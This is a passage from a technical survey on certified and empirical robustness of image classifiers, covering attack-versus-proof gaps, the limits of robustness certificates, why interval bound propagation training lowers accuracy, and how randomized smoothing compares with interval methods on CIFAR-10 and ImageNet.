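The standard forms of adversarial training lost three to five points, but the variant in the last row lost 40, so training on attacks doesn't guarantee that the reported accuracy will hold up.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. An attack designed for a particular network can lower its accuracy further than AutoAttack does, as happened with MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore lists each network's AutoAttack accuracy beside the lowest accuracy found by any known attack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

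A new attack that cut the robust accuracy of the leading adversarially trained networks by ten or more points, at the same radius, would vindicate the critics. Failed attacks can't prove them wrong, however many there are, because, as Athalye and colleagues note, one successful attack breaks a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### The gap between attack and proof

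An attack gives a lower bound on a network's worst-case error, and a proof gives an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a PGD error of 65.42% and a verified error of 66.94%, so its true worst-case error lies within a range of about 1.5 points, or 152 of the 10,000 test images.

Croce and Hein tested a certified MNIST network whose published evaluation reported 96.4% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.3, with a proven minimum of 93.3%. AutoAttack lowered the 96.4% to 94.0%. The original attack had been too weak, but the proof had already established that a stronger attack at that radius could lower accuracy by only about three more points. The network also resisted AutoAttack better than any other MNIST network they tested.

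The gap is much wider for adversarially trained networks. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, without training it to be verifiable. The network has about two million parameters and classifies 80% of clean images correctly. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared four verifiers on this network at a radius of 2/255, using 200 test images. Under PGD attack, the network still classified 65.0% of these images correctly.

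| Verifier | Certified accuracy (%) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 21.5 | 0.5 seconds |
| SDP-FO | 32.8 | over 25 hours |
| PRIMA | 38.0 | 344 seconds |
| β-CROWN | 46.5 | 32 seconds |

SDP-FO is Dathathri and colleagues' own verifier, and its figure comes from their 500 test images. It describes each ReLU with quadratic constraints, which preserve more of the dependence between neurons than linear bounds do. PRIMA bounds several neurons jointly. β-CROWN uses branch and bound, where each split adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0, that CROWN's backward pass can't use. β-CROWN adds a multiple of that condition to the bound and adjusts the multiple to tighten the bound. Every non-negative multiple gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop early without making the proof unsound.

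Even the best of these verifiers leaves a gap of 18.5 points, or 37 of the 200 images. At the same radius, Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network has a gap of less than six points, using only a fast incomplete verifier. The adversarially trained network has higher accuracy under attack (65.0% against 59.7%) but lower certified accuracy (46.5% against 54.0%). A sample of 200 images leaves several points of uncertainty, but even exact figures wouldn't show which network is more robust, because the ranges between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack overlap.

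An image that a verifier fails to certify may still be robust. All four verifiers analysed the same weights, so the rise from 21.5% to 46.5% came from better proofs. The difference was much larger on an adversarially trained MNIST network that Dathathri and colleagues also tested, at a radius of 0.1. A linear relaxation certified 0.4% of the images and SDP-FO certified 87.8%, while 95.2% were still correctly classified under a PGD attack. Most of the images that the linear relaxation failed to certify were therefore robust.

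Exact error rates on small networks have also tended to be close to the rates found by attacks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) determined, for every test image, whether a perturbation within a radius of 0.2 could make one MNIST network misclassify it. PGD had found errors on 9.54% of the images, and the best earlier proof had shown that the error was at most 17.50%. The exact error was 10.68%. Wong and colleagues' exact check of small adversarially trained networks came within a percentage point of the PGD result.

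It's unclear whether this holds for large networks. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap widened as networks grew, and the leading adversarially trained networks are far larger than theirs. If a complete verifier could determine whether a large adversarially trained network is robust on each of a few hundred images, the share found vulnerable would show how much the network's adversarial accuracy overstates its robustness. Current verifiers can't yet come close to doing this, as Melis and colleagues' attempts on their teacher networks showed.

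### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, within a stated radius in a stated norm. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid the guarantee by working in a different norm. For an image with d input values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d, because the corners of a larger box would lie outside the ball. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 (a third of one brightness level) on full-size ImageNet images. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03.

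A smoothing certificate also holds only with high probability, and it covers only the majority vote over the base network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. A base network that classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly may still misclassify the original image or one very close to it. Someone who deploys the base network alone to save computation therefore loses the guarantee.

Adversarial accuracy, like a certificate, holds only for a particular norm, radius and set of inputs. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness to perturbations measured in other ways.

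### Certificates and security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make deployed systems secure. The certified answer may be wrong, and a deployed system has no test labels to check it against. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and chooses the same class with 75% probability. Smoothing would certify every answer, although most of them would be wrong.

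An attacked image can also receive a certificate for the wrong class, so a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the image. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radius knows to skip the region within it when searching for an adversarial example. They worry most about how people will understand the word "guarantee", because users may neglect other protections, which would turn certification into "security theater".

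They ask researchers to explain these limits clearly and to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also want tests on more realistic data, guarantees that cover several norms or other kinds of change, and methods for systems other than classifiers. Different kinds of certificate need fairer comparisons of computing time, memory and how well they run in parallel. The annual verification competition compares only methods related to bound propagation. They also call for open, carefully checked software, modelled on the OpenDP project for differential privacy.

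Cullen and colleagues consider two objections to their argument. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still tools for specialists, who understand the limits. They answer that specialists also need clear explanations, and that less technical users will eventually rely on the same claims.

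A stronger reply compares the certified radius with the largest change the attacker can make. Suppose a system receives an image and certifies its class within an ℓ2 radius of 0.6, and the attacker can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. The original image must then lie within the certified radius, so the classifier would have given it the same class.

The same reasoning limits the radius of a certificate for the wrong class. If the original image had a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by 0.8, the altered image can be certified for a wrong class with a radius of at most 0.3, because two certified balls with different answers can't overlap. If the attacker's limit is known, a certificate's radius therefore gives evidence about tampering, though its existence alone does not. Cullen and colleagues agree that an attacker can't change the answer if their limit is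 known and falls within the certified radius. The remaining disagreement is whether a real attacker would respect any such limit.

Dathathri and colleagues partly answer the complaint about norms. They verified a network that reconstructs digits from a short numerical code, and allowed the code to vary instead of the pixels. Codes like this can represent natural variation, such as changes in lighting. They also point out that some safety-critical systems, such as learned controllers on embedded devices, use networks small enough to verify.

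Records of real attacks would help settle whether certificates improve security. If most successful attacks used changes outside the certified norm and radius, Cullen and colleagues' main objection would be right in practice. Testing their concern that certificates help attackers requires running the same attack with and without access to the certified radii. An attacker who has the weights can compute the radii anyway, so hiding them only helps when the weights are secret too. Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can make people careless, by analogy with differential privacy, where researchers have studied how explanations affect users' confidence. A similar study could compare the precautions operators take with and without a certified model.

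## Why interval training costs accuracy

Researchers also disagree about why certified training reduces clean accuracy so much. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best interval-trained networks misclassify about 45% of the unmodified images. Interval arithmetic may be too crude to certify any accurate network. Alternatively, good weights may exist but the optimiser fails to find them, or the networks may be too small or badly designed for the task.

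### Looser bounds, better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five kinds of bound and found that training with tighter bounds gave worse results, although they overstate the worst case by less and so ought to help. The second column of the table measures each bound's tightness by the average certified accuracy it gives an ordinarily trained MNIST network over radii from 0 to 0.07. The last two columns give the certified accuracy of networks trained and certified with the same bound. All figures are percentages.

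| Bound | Ordinary network | MNIST, trained for 0.3 | CIFAR-10, trained for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 10 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 25 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP with β = 1 | 31 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Convex adversarial polytope | 43 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 48 | 70.2 | out of memory |

hBox is a hybrid zonotope that keeps the dependence between neurons except at unstable ReLUs, where it uses a plain interval. On MNIST, the order after training is almost the reverse of the order before it. The CIFAR-10 column is less reliable, because IBP trained for 3,200 epochs while hBox and the polytope method had 240 and used a random approximation.

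Tighter bounds alone can't replace certified training. Jovanović and colleagues trained an MNIST network with PGD at a radius of 0.3. It kept 91.0% accuracy under attack, but CROWN, the best of the five certification methods tested on it, gave a certified accuracy of only 11.9%.

The paradox also depends on the radius. On a small MNIST network with only dense layers, the polytope method certified more images than IBP at radius 0.1 (92.5% versus 89.5%) and 0.2 (85.1% versus 82.4%), but fewer at 0.3 (64.2% versus 74.0%). This matches the CIFAR-10 results, where linear relaxation does well at 2/255 and poorly at 8/255.

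### Networks adapt to their verifier

A method that is tighter on ordinary networks is not necessarily tighter on a network trained with IBP. The first section gave one example, an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. The table gives the full comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Each row is one IBP-trained network, and the values are verified error in percent.

| Test set and radius | IBP | CROWN | Convex adversarial polytope |
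|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83 | 7.05 | 8.90 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37 | 24.17 | 45.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68 | 65.26 | 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76 | 99.57 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75 | 60.83 | 62.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34 | 82.68 | 91.44 |

At a radius of 0.4, IBP proves the MNIST network robust on 83% of the images, while CROWN does so on fewer than 0.5%.

CROWN can give a looser bound than IBP because its lower line for a ReLU may fall below zero. Suppose a margin is 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x is in [−1, 1] and the weight w is 0.2. IBP gives the exact minimum of 1. CROWN's lower line has slope 1 and falls to −0.8, so its lower bound on the margin is only 0.2.

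IBP training lowers only the IBP loss, so it can produce weights that make CROWN's bounds loose. CROWN training can also produce weights that make IBP's bounds loose. On the MNIST network from the first table, CROWN training gave 70.2% certified accuracy under CROWN and 0% under IBP. IBP training gave 86.8% under IBP, 46.7% under CROWN and 12.4% under the polytope method. Jovanović and colleagues list those last two figures the other way round, but their main results show that the column labels are swapped.

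Adaptation explains why IBP can certify the networks it trains, but not why training with a tighter method fails to produce equally good networks.

### Why tighter bounds are harder to train on

For any fixed network, a strictly tighter bound certifies every image that a looser one does. A method with strictly tighter bounds than IBP would therefore certify at least as many images on the weights that give IBP its highest possible certified accuracy. With a perfect optimiser, training with that method could not result in lower certified accuracy than training with IBP.

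hBox is strictly tighter than IBP in this sense, yet it certified three points less on MNIST. Ten IBP runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For this pair of methods, the fault must lie with the optimisation. The proof doesn't extend to CROWN, which is tighter than IBP on some networks and looser on others.

Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the bounds that make optimisation harder. The first is discontinuity, which the single ReLU above also shows. When w is slightly below zero, the negative side of the range is longer, so CROWN uses a flat lower line and its bound is 1. When w is slightly above zero, CROWN switches to a slope of 1 and the bound drops to about 0, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides. The gradient describes only the local slope, so gradient descent does not account for the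 drop. hBox bounds also jump when a ReLU changes between stable and unstable, but the bounds from IBP and the polytope method change continuously with the weights.

The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. With IBP or hBox, the bound is piecewise linear. With the polytope method or CROWN, the upper line of an unstable ReLU has slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights. Later layers add and multiply many such fractions, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with five dense layers of 400 neurons, the worst-case degree is above 10^12. The degree may be far lower in real networks, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

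Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of discontinuity more directly by deliberately loosening IBP's bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Another widened it by an amount that followed a sawtooth pattern and never exceeded the fixed amount, so its bounds were tighter but had jumps. With a maximum widening of 2, the fixed version certified 73% of the MNIST images. The sawtooth version certified 78% with one jump per unit and 25% with 300. The benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps made training much worse.

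These two properties separate IBP from the other methods, but they don't predict how the other methods rank. CROWN has both faults and the polytope method has only high sensitivity, yet they did about equally well on the convolutional MNIST network. CROWN-IBP with β = 1 also has both faults, but it beat CROWN and the polytope method. The explanation does fit the effect of the radius, since a smaller box leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified bounds, but fixing one property usually made another worse, and none beat IBP.

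### Accurate networks with tight intervals exist

The difficulty of optimising with tighter bounds does not explain why IBP, which avoids that difficulty, gives such low clean accuracy. Perhaps no accurate network has tight interval bounds.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved otherwise. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and choose any error δ > 0. Then some ReLU network has interval bounds that satisfy

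[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP output ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for every box in the region, where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f over that box. Any trained network is itself a continuous function. Another network therefore exists that gives nearly the same outputs and that IBP can certify almost as well as a complete verifier could certify the original.

The way a network computes a function matters, as a simple ramp shows. The ramp equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

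- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

Over the box [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second.

Baader and colleagues build their network by cutting the target function f into thin horizontal slices and assembling each slice from small bumps on a grid. Clipping keeps the interval error of each slice below the slice's height. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the construction impractical for images. The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. It doesn't bound the network's size or provide a way to train it.

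### The three-point impossibility theorem

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved an apparently opposite result for three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust around each one at every radius below 1. But for every ReLU network, there is some radius below 1 at which IBP fails to certify one of the points.

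The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that IBP certifies all three points at every radius below 1. The network's output is then positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is zero at −1 and at 1.
2. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, some box strictly between them has interval bounds that include that output.
3. Some box strictly inside [−1, 1] therefore has interval bounds that include zero. But that box lies within a radius below 1 of the middle point, where IBP was supposed to prove the output positive.

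A family of small networks shows why this doesn't contradict the approximation theorem. For c between 0 and 1, let

m = 1 − k·ReLU(x − c) − k·ReLU(−x − c), with k = 1/(1 − c)

The output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. IBP certifies the outer points at every radius below 1, but the middle point only at radii below (1 + c)/2. This limit is 0.5 for c = 0, 0.9 for c = 0.8 and 0.99 for c = 0.98. So for any given radius below 1, there is a network for which IBP certifies all the points, but no single network allows this at every such radius.

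The approximation theorem allows an error of δ. As the radius approaches 1, the true minimum of the output around the middle point approaches zero and eventually falls below any fixed δ. Certifying a larger radius then requires a new network with a smaller δ.

Mirman and colleagues say their theorem explains why certified networks have low accuracy. It supports that claim only weakly, because benchmarks fix one radius in advance and the theorem doesn't rule out success at any single radius below half the gap.

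Their other theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The data points lie on a line at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes. For any radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify all the points for any such network once there are at least ⌈2/α + 5⌉ of them. At α = 0.5, this happens with nine points. The output has to keep changing direction to alternate between classes, and neurons that turned it earlier remain active farther along the line. Their contributions to the slope largely cancel, but IBP adds up their absolute values. Ordinary verification does not have this limit, since a network with one hidden layer can be truly robust on any such set of points. Extra layers also remove the limit, by the approximation theorem.

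### When IBP training is sure to succeed

The existence of good weights doesn't mean that training will find them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that it can, with high probability, reach a state where IBP certifies every training example. Their proof assumes:

- a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two classes and random initial weights
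- training of the hidden layer only, in infinitely small steps
- no two training inputs that are multiples of each other, even after perturbation
- a very wide hidden layer and a very small radius

The permitted radius is inversely proportional to d^2.5·n^3, where d is the number of input values and n the number of training examples. For 1,000 MNIST digits, that product is about 2 × 10^16, so the guarantee almost certainly covers only radii far below those used in practice. Above the permitted radius, the proof gives no guarantee, however wide the network is.

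Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to tell twos from fives. At a radius of 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, the networks did no better than guessing. These runs probably exaggerate the difficulty because they used a fixed radius, whereas practical IBP training increases it gradually.

### What tight intervals require of the weights

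In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) study what IBP training does to the network. They define tightness as the radius of the smallest box containing all reachable outputs, divided by the radius of the box IBP computes. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are very loose.

Without ReLUs, both radii are easy to calculate. For two layers with weight matrices W1 and W2, they are

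smallest box: |W2·W1|·ε

IBP: |W2|·|W1|·ε

In the two-input network from the earlier sections, z1 − z2 equals 2·x2. Over inputs with radius 0.5, this difference has a true radius of 1 and an IBP radius of 2, so its tightness is 0.5.

Tightness is 1 only if no cancellation occurs. An input can affect an output through many hidden neurons, and all those effects must have the same sign. For a 10 × 10 product of nonzero entries, this leaves only 19 of the 100 signs free to choose. Ordinary networks rely on cancellation to compare features, so training for tight intervals limits what they can compute.

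Random initial weights largely cancel one another, so IBP's bounds start out loose. Mao and colleagues proved that for two linear layers with d neurons between them, initial tightness is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Quadrupling the width halves the tightness, and adding layers reduces it exponentially. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't affect tightness, because the exact radius and IBP's radius grow by the same factor. The initialisation from Shi and colleagues therefore keeps the intervals from exploding but doesn't bring IBP's bounds closer to the exact ones.

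They also proved that following the gradient of the added IBP loss increases tightness in linear networks. The proof assumes that tightness is the same for every input and output, and that changing the weights affects the IBP radii sufficiently more than the true radii. To check this on ReLU networks, they measured tightness for boxes so small that no ReLU changes state. The next table shows their results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval bounds, and its accuracies come from earlier work.

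| Radius | Training | Tightness | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

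Clean accuracy falls at both radii as tightness rises. At 2/255, certified accuracy falls too, so IBP makes the network much tighter than a good verifier needs. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

The methods differ in more than tightness, so the table alone can't show that tightness lowers accuracy. A better test varied only the size of SABR's smaller box, at a radius of 2/255. Shrinking the box to about 40% of full size lowered tightness to about 0.5 and raised both clean and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy fell at smaller sizes, as it did in Müller and colleagues' experiments.

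### Width helps more than depth

Mao and colleagues expected IBP to work better with wide networks than with deep ones, since depth reduces initial tightness much faster than width does. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network up to 16 times the standard width kept increasing the share, though by less each time.

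Width also matters because boxes are hard to compress. Suppose the data vary in only 100 directions within a much larger space. A linear layer with 100 neurons can store each point exactly, and a second layer can restore it. But if those directions are random, compressing and restoring a box multiplies its radius by about 8 with the best possible bounds and by about 64 with IBP. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth by copying each value.

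The gains on test images are small. Doubling the width raised IBP-R's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 60.9% to 62.0%, and SABR's at 8/255 from 34.1% to 35.0%. Most other gains were below half a percentage point, which is within the variation that Kaulen and colleagues found between random seeds. In Mao and colleagues' figures, IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.2% to 34.0%, although they report an improvement in every setting.

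### Which explanation fits best

If an accurate and robust continuous classifier exists at a fixed radius, the approximation theorem implies that some network is both accurate and certifiable with IBP at that radius, so interval arithmetic is not an absolute barrier. Baader and colleagues point out that a failure to find such a network then means that the network tried was too small or that the optimiser failed.

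Optimisation difficulty best explains why tighter bounds do worse in training at large radii. Even with better tuning, CROWN-IBP still trailed plain IBP slightly at 8/255 in the 2026 search by Kaulen and colleagues. Melis and colleagues noted the same year that all recent leading certified training methods still rely on IBP.

IBP's low clean accuracy fits better with the restriction on the weights. In the four-layer network at 8/255, IBP training gave 27 points less clean accuracy than PGD training, so resistance to attacks can't account for the whole loss. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because adding width improved the fit to the training images. At 2/255, methods that demand less tightness have already recovered much of the loss.

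At 8/255, it is unclear whether accuracy suffers because the networks lack capacity or because optimisation fails. Doubling the width helped little, but this doesn't rule out a lack of capacity, since the construction behind the approximation theorem needs networks far larger than anyone could train. SortNet's result suggests that the design of the network may also matter. If someone found weights for the standard seven-layer network that greatly improved both clean and IBP-certified accuracy, we would know that current training misses good solutions. A proof that no such weights exist would show that the network itself is the limitation.

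## How the three routes compare on the same threat and at scale

Most published results for randomized smoothing are for ℓ2 balls, while most for interval bound propagation and adversarial training are for ℓ∞ boxes, so the best-known figures are for different threats. A fair comparison has to use the same threat for all three, and the ℓ∞ box is a better choice than the ℓ2 ball because smoothing can certify ℓ2 balls large enough to contain some boxes of the usual sizes, while interval certificates cover only tiny ℓ2 balls.

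### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

In d dimensions, an ℓ2 certificate must have a radius of at least ε√d to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

| ℓ∞ threat | Input values (d) | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,072 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 150,528 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 150,528 | 3.04 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.09 |

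This conversion gives only a lower bound on smoothing's ℓ∞ robustness, possibly a loose one, because the ℓ2 ball contains far more than the ℓ∞ box. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 covers the 2/255 box, but it also covers images in which one colour value has changed by 111/255. A smoothed classifier that fails on such an image can't be certified at that radius, even if it classifies every image in the box correctly.

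On MNIST the conversion fails. With an ℓ2 budget of 8.4, an attacker can turn 70 of the 784 pixels from black to white, which is enough to draw a different digit. A classifier that kept its answer across such balls would have to be wrong about many digits. Smoothing would also need noise with σ of at least 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white, because even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. Tuned interval training certifies 94.0% of the digits for the same box.

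The same limit explains why smoothing has no entry at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255. That radius needs σ of at least 1.6, and the largest σ in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues is 1.0.

### The dimension barrier

Gaussian noise is spherically symmetric, so another kind of noise might suit an ℓ∞ box better. Cohen and colleagues left this question open in 2019. In February 2020, three groups published results that point to the same limit.

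Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, calculated how much noise any such method needs. The argument has three steps:

1. The certificate must hold for every base classifier, as long as the top class leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the vote. This is possible only if shifting the noise by a permitted perturbation v changes the probability of any region by at most δ. Otherwise, some base classifier could answer "A" in exactly that region, and the shift would overturn its vote.
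2. Consider the noise along the direction of v. Compare the share of it beyond some point with the share beyond a second point, farther along by the length of v. A shift by v turns one share into the other, so they differ by at most δ, and the stretch in between holds at most a share δ of the noise. With δ = 0.1, the noise must spread over at least ten such stretches.
3. A box in many dimensions has many long diagonals. At least d/2 of them are perpendicular to one another and have an ℓ2 length of at least ε√(d/2). In two dimensions, they are (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε). The noise has to be wide along all of them, and Pythagoras's theorem adds up the squared widths.

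The average noise variance per input value must therefore be at least

(ε²·d/800) · (1 − δ)/δ²

For an ℓ2 ball, the same calculation gives a bound without the factor d. Gaussian smoothing with the √d conversion also needs variance proportional to d, so Blum and colleagues call it almost optimal for ℓ∞.

"Almost optimal" refers only to how the required noise grows with d. For a full-size ImageNet image at 8/255, with δ = 0.5, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, while Gaussian smoothing needs about 18. The theorem therefore does not rule out a distribution that needs up to 30 times less noise than Gaussian smoothing.

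Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, object that a large noise requirement is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't prove that classification fails. They instead prove that, for large d, no smoothing distribution can certify nontrivial accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, even if the distribution changes from input to input. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best possible dependence on d, even for norms above ℓ2. These results describe how the limits scale with d, so they don't determine what smoothing can certify at 2/255 on an image of a given size.

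An experiment by Blum and colleagues gives some support to the objection about indirect evidence. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, which keeps σ/√d constant. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. Doubling the noise did little harm, presumably because the network could average neighbouring pixels that held the same information. Redundant pixels therefore need not make ℓ∞ certification harder.

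The barrier applies only to ℓp norms with p above 2. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values, the noise per pixel doesn't have to grow with image size. Yang and colleagues used uniform noise for this norm, together with a training method that stabilises predictions under noise. They certified 39% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

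### Attempts to get around the barrier

Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to certificates that use only the probabilities of the labels under noise. A method could get around the theorem's limit by collecting more information about the base classifier or by working in fewer dimensions. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension, for example by compressing the image with an autoencoder before adding noise, but left this to later work.

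The 2023 survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* describes attempts of both kinds. Dimensionality reduction has improved the guarantees in theory. Double sampling randomized smoothing (DSRS) also counts votes under a second noise distribution, which gives more information about the shape of the decision region. Still, the survey found a lot of theory about the barrier and little work on overcoming it. For ℓ∞, a 2024 method that Sun and colleagues mention splits a fixed noise budget between two stages, but its ability to adapt to individual inputs is limited. The barrier remains, but it applies to a particular kind of certificate and doesn't show that high-dimensional ℓ∞ certificates are impossible.

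### CIFAR-10 on equal terms

At 2/255, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, which is well within the range it can certify. Blum and colleagues compared smoothing with the certified networks of the time, using each method's published figures and excluding networks trained with extra data. Their own network has 110 layers and was trained with σ = 0.12 and TRADES.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy at 2/255 (%) |
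|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with TRADES (2020) | 78.8 | 62.6 |
| Smoothing with adversarial training (2019) | 82.1 | 60.8 |
| CROWN-IBP (2019) | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| Convex adversarial polytope (2018) | 68.3 | 53.9 |
| DiffAI (2018) | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| IBP (2018) | 70.2 | 50.0 |

In 2020, smoothing was therefore more than eight points ahead of interval training in certified accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm, which interval methods are designed for, despite the unfavourable conversion from ℓ2. It also had higher clean accuracy. Blum and colleagues still considered the result too weak for security-critical use, for which they suggested a certified accuracy of at least 70%.

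Interval-based methods have since caught up. One of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues tuned in 2026 reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy, and AD-CERT certified 65.1%. These guarantees are also deterministic. But the lead is small, and tuning on test images has probably inflated some of the interval figures.

Extra data narrows the gap further. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the source of the table's second row, reports that with additional unlabelled images its method certified 63% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers slightly more than 2/255. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a smoothed classifier with a diffusion denoiser, which certified 57.0% at the same radius and classified 86.6% of the clean images correctly. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of any of the interval-trained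 networks at 2/255, so smoothing remains competitive for someone who puts clean accuracy first.

The result at 8/255 is clearer. Smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to cover the box. At 1.75, Salman and colleagues certified 24% of the images, or 25% with extra data or pre-training, compared with 10% for Cohen and colleagues. AD-CERT certified 35.8% for the box, and plain IBP came within half a percentage point of that after tuning.

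Newer smoothing methods haven't closed this gap. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned dual method certified 8.8%, compared with 7.3% for a fixed noise level of σ = 1.0. They designed the dual method for a range of radii, and diffusion denoisers have helped most at small radii. Interval training therefore leads by about 11 points at 8/255, although the smoothing certificates cover many perturbations that the interval certificates don't.

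### ImageNet: a floor against a ceiling

Shafahi and colleagues compared free adversarial training with smoothing on ImageNet in 2019. They treated an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 as roughly equivalent to an ℓ2 radius of 3, at which Cohen and colleagues had certified 12% accuracy with smoothing. Their own ResNet-50 had 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under a 100-step PGD attack at 2/255, compared with 76.0% and 0.04% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training the robust model took less than 50 hours on one workstation with four P100 graphics processors.

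The 12% is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy at 2/255, and the 43.4% is an upper bound on the adversarially trained network's, so the gap between them doesn't measure a difference in robustness. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 44%, so its true accuracy at 2/255 could be almost anywhere from 12% to 44%, and the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere below 43.4%.

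Other evidence suggests that the ceiling is close to the network's true robust accuracy. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 lowered the free-trained network's accuracy by only about 0.1 points. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a free-trained CIFAR-10 network by about five points, and a similar drop on ImageNet would leave nearly 39%.

Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3.5 to 17%, from the 9% that Cohen and colleagues had reported. That radius covers all ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, so accuracy against those perturbations is also at least 17%.

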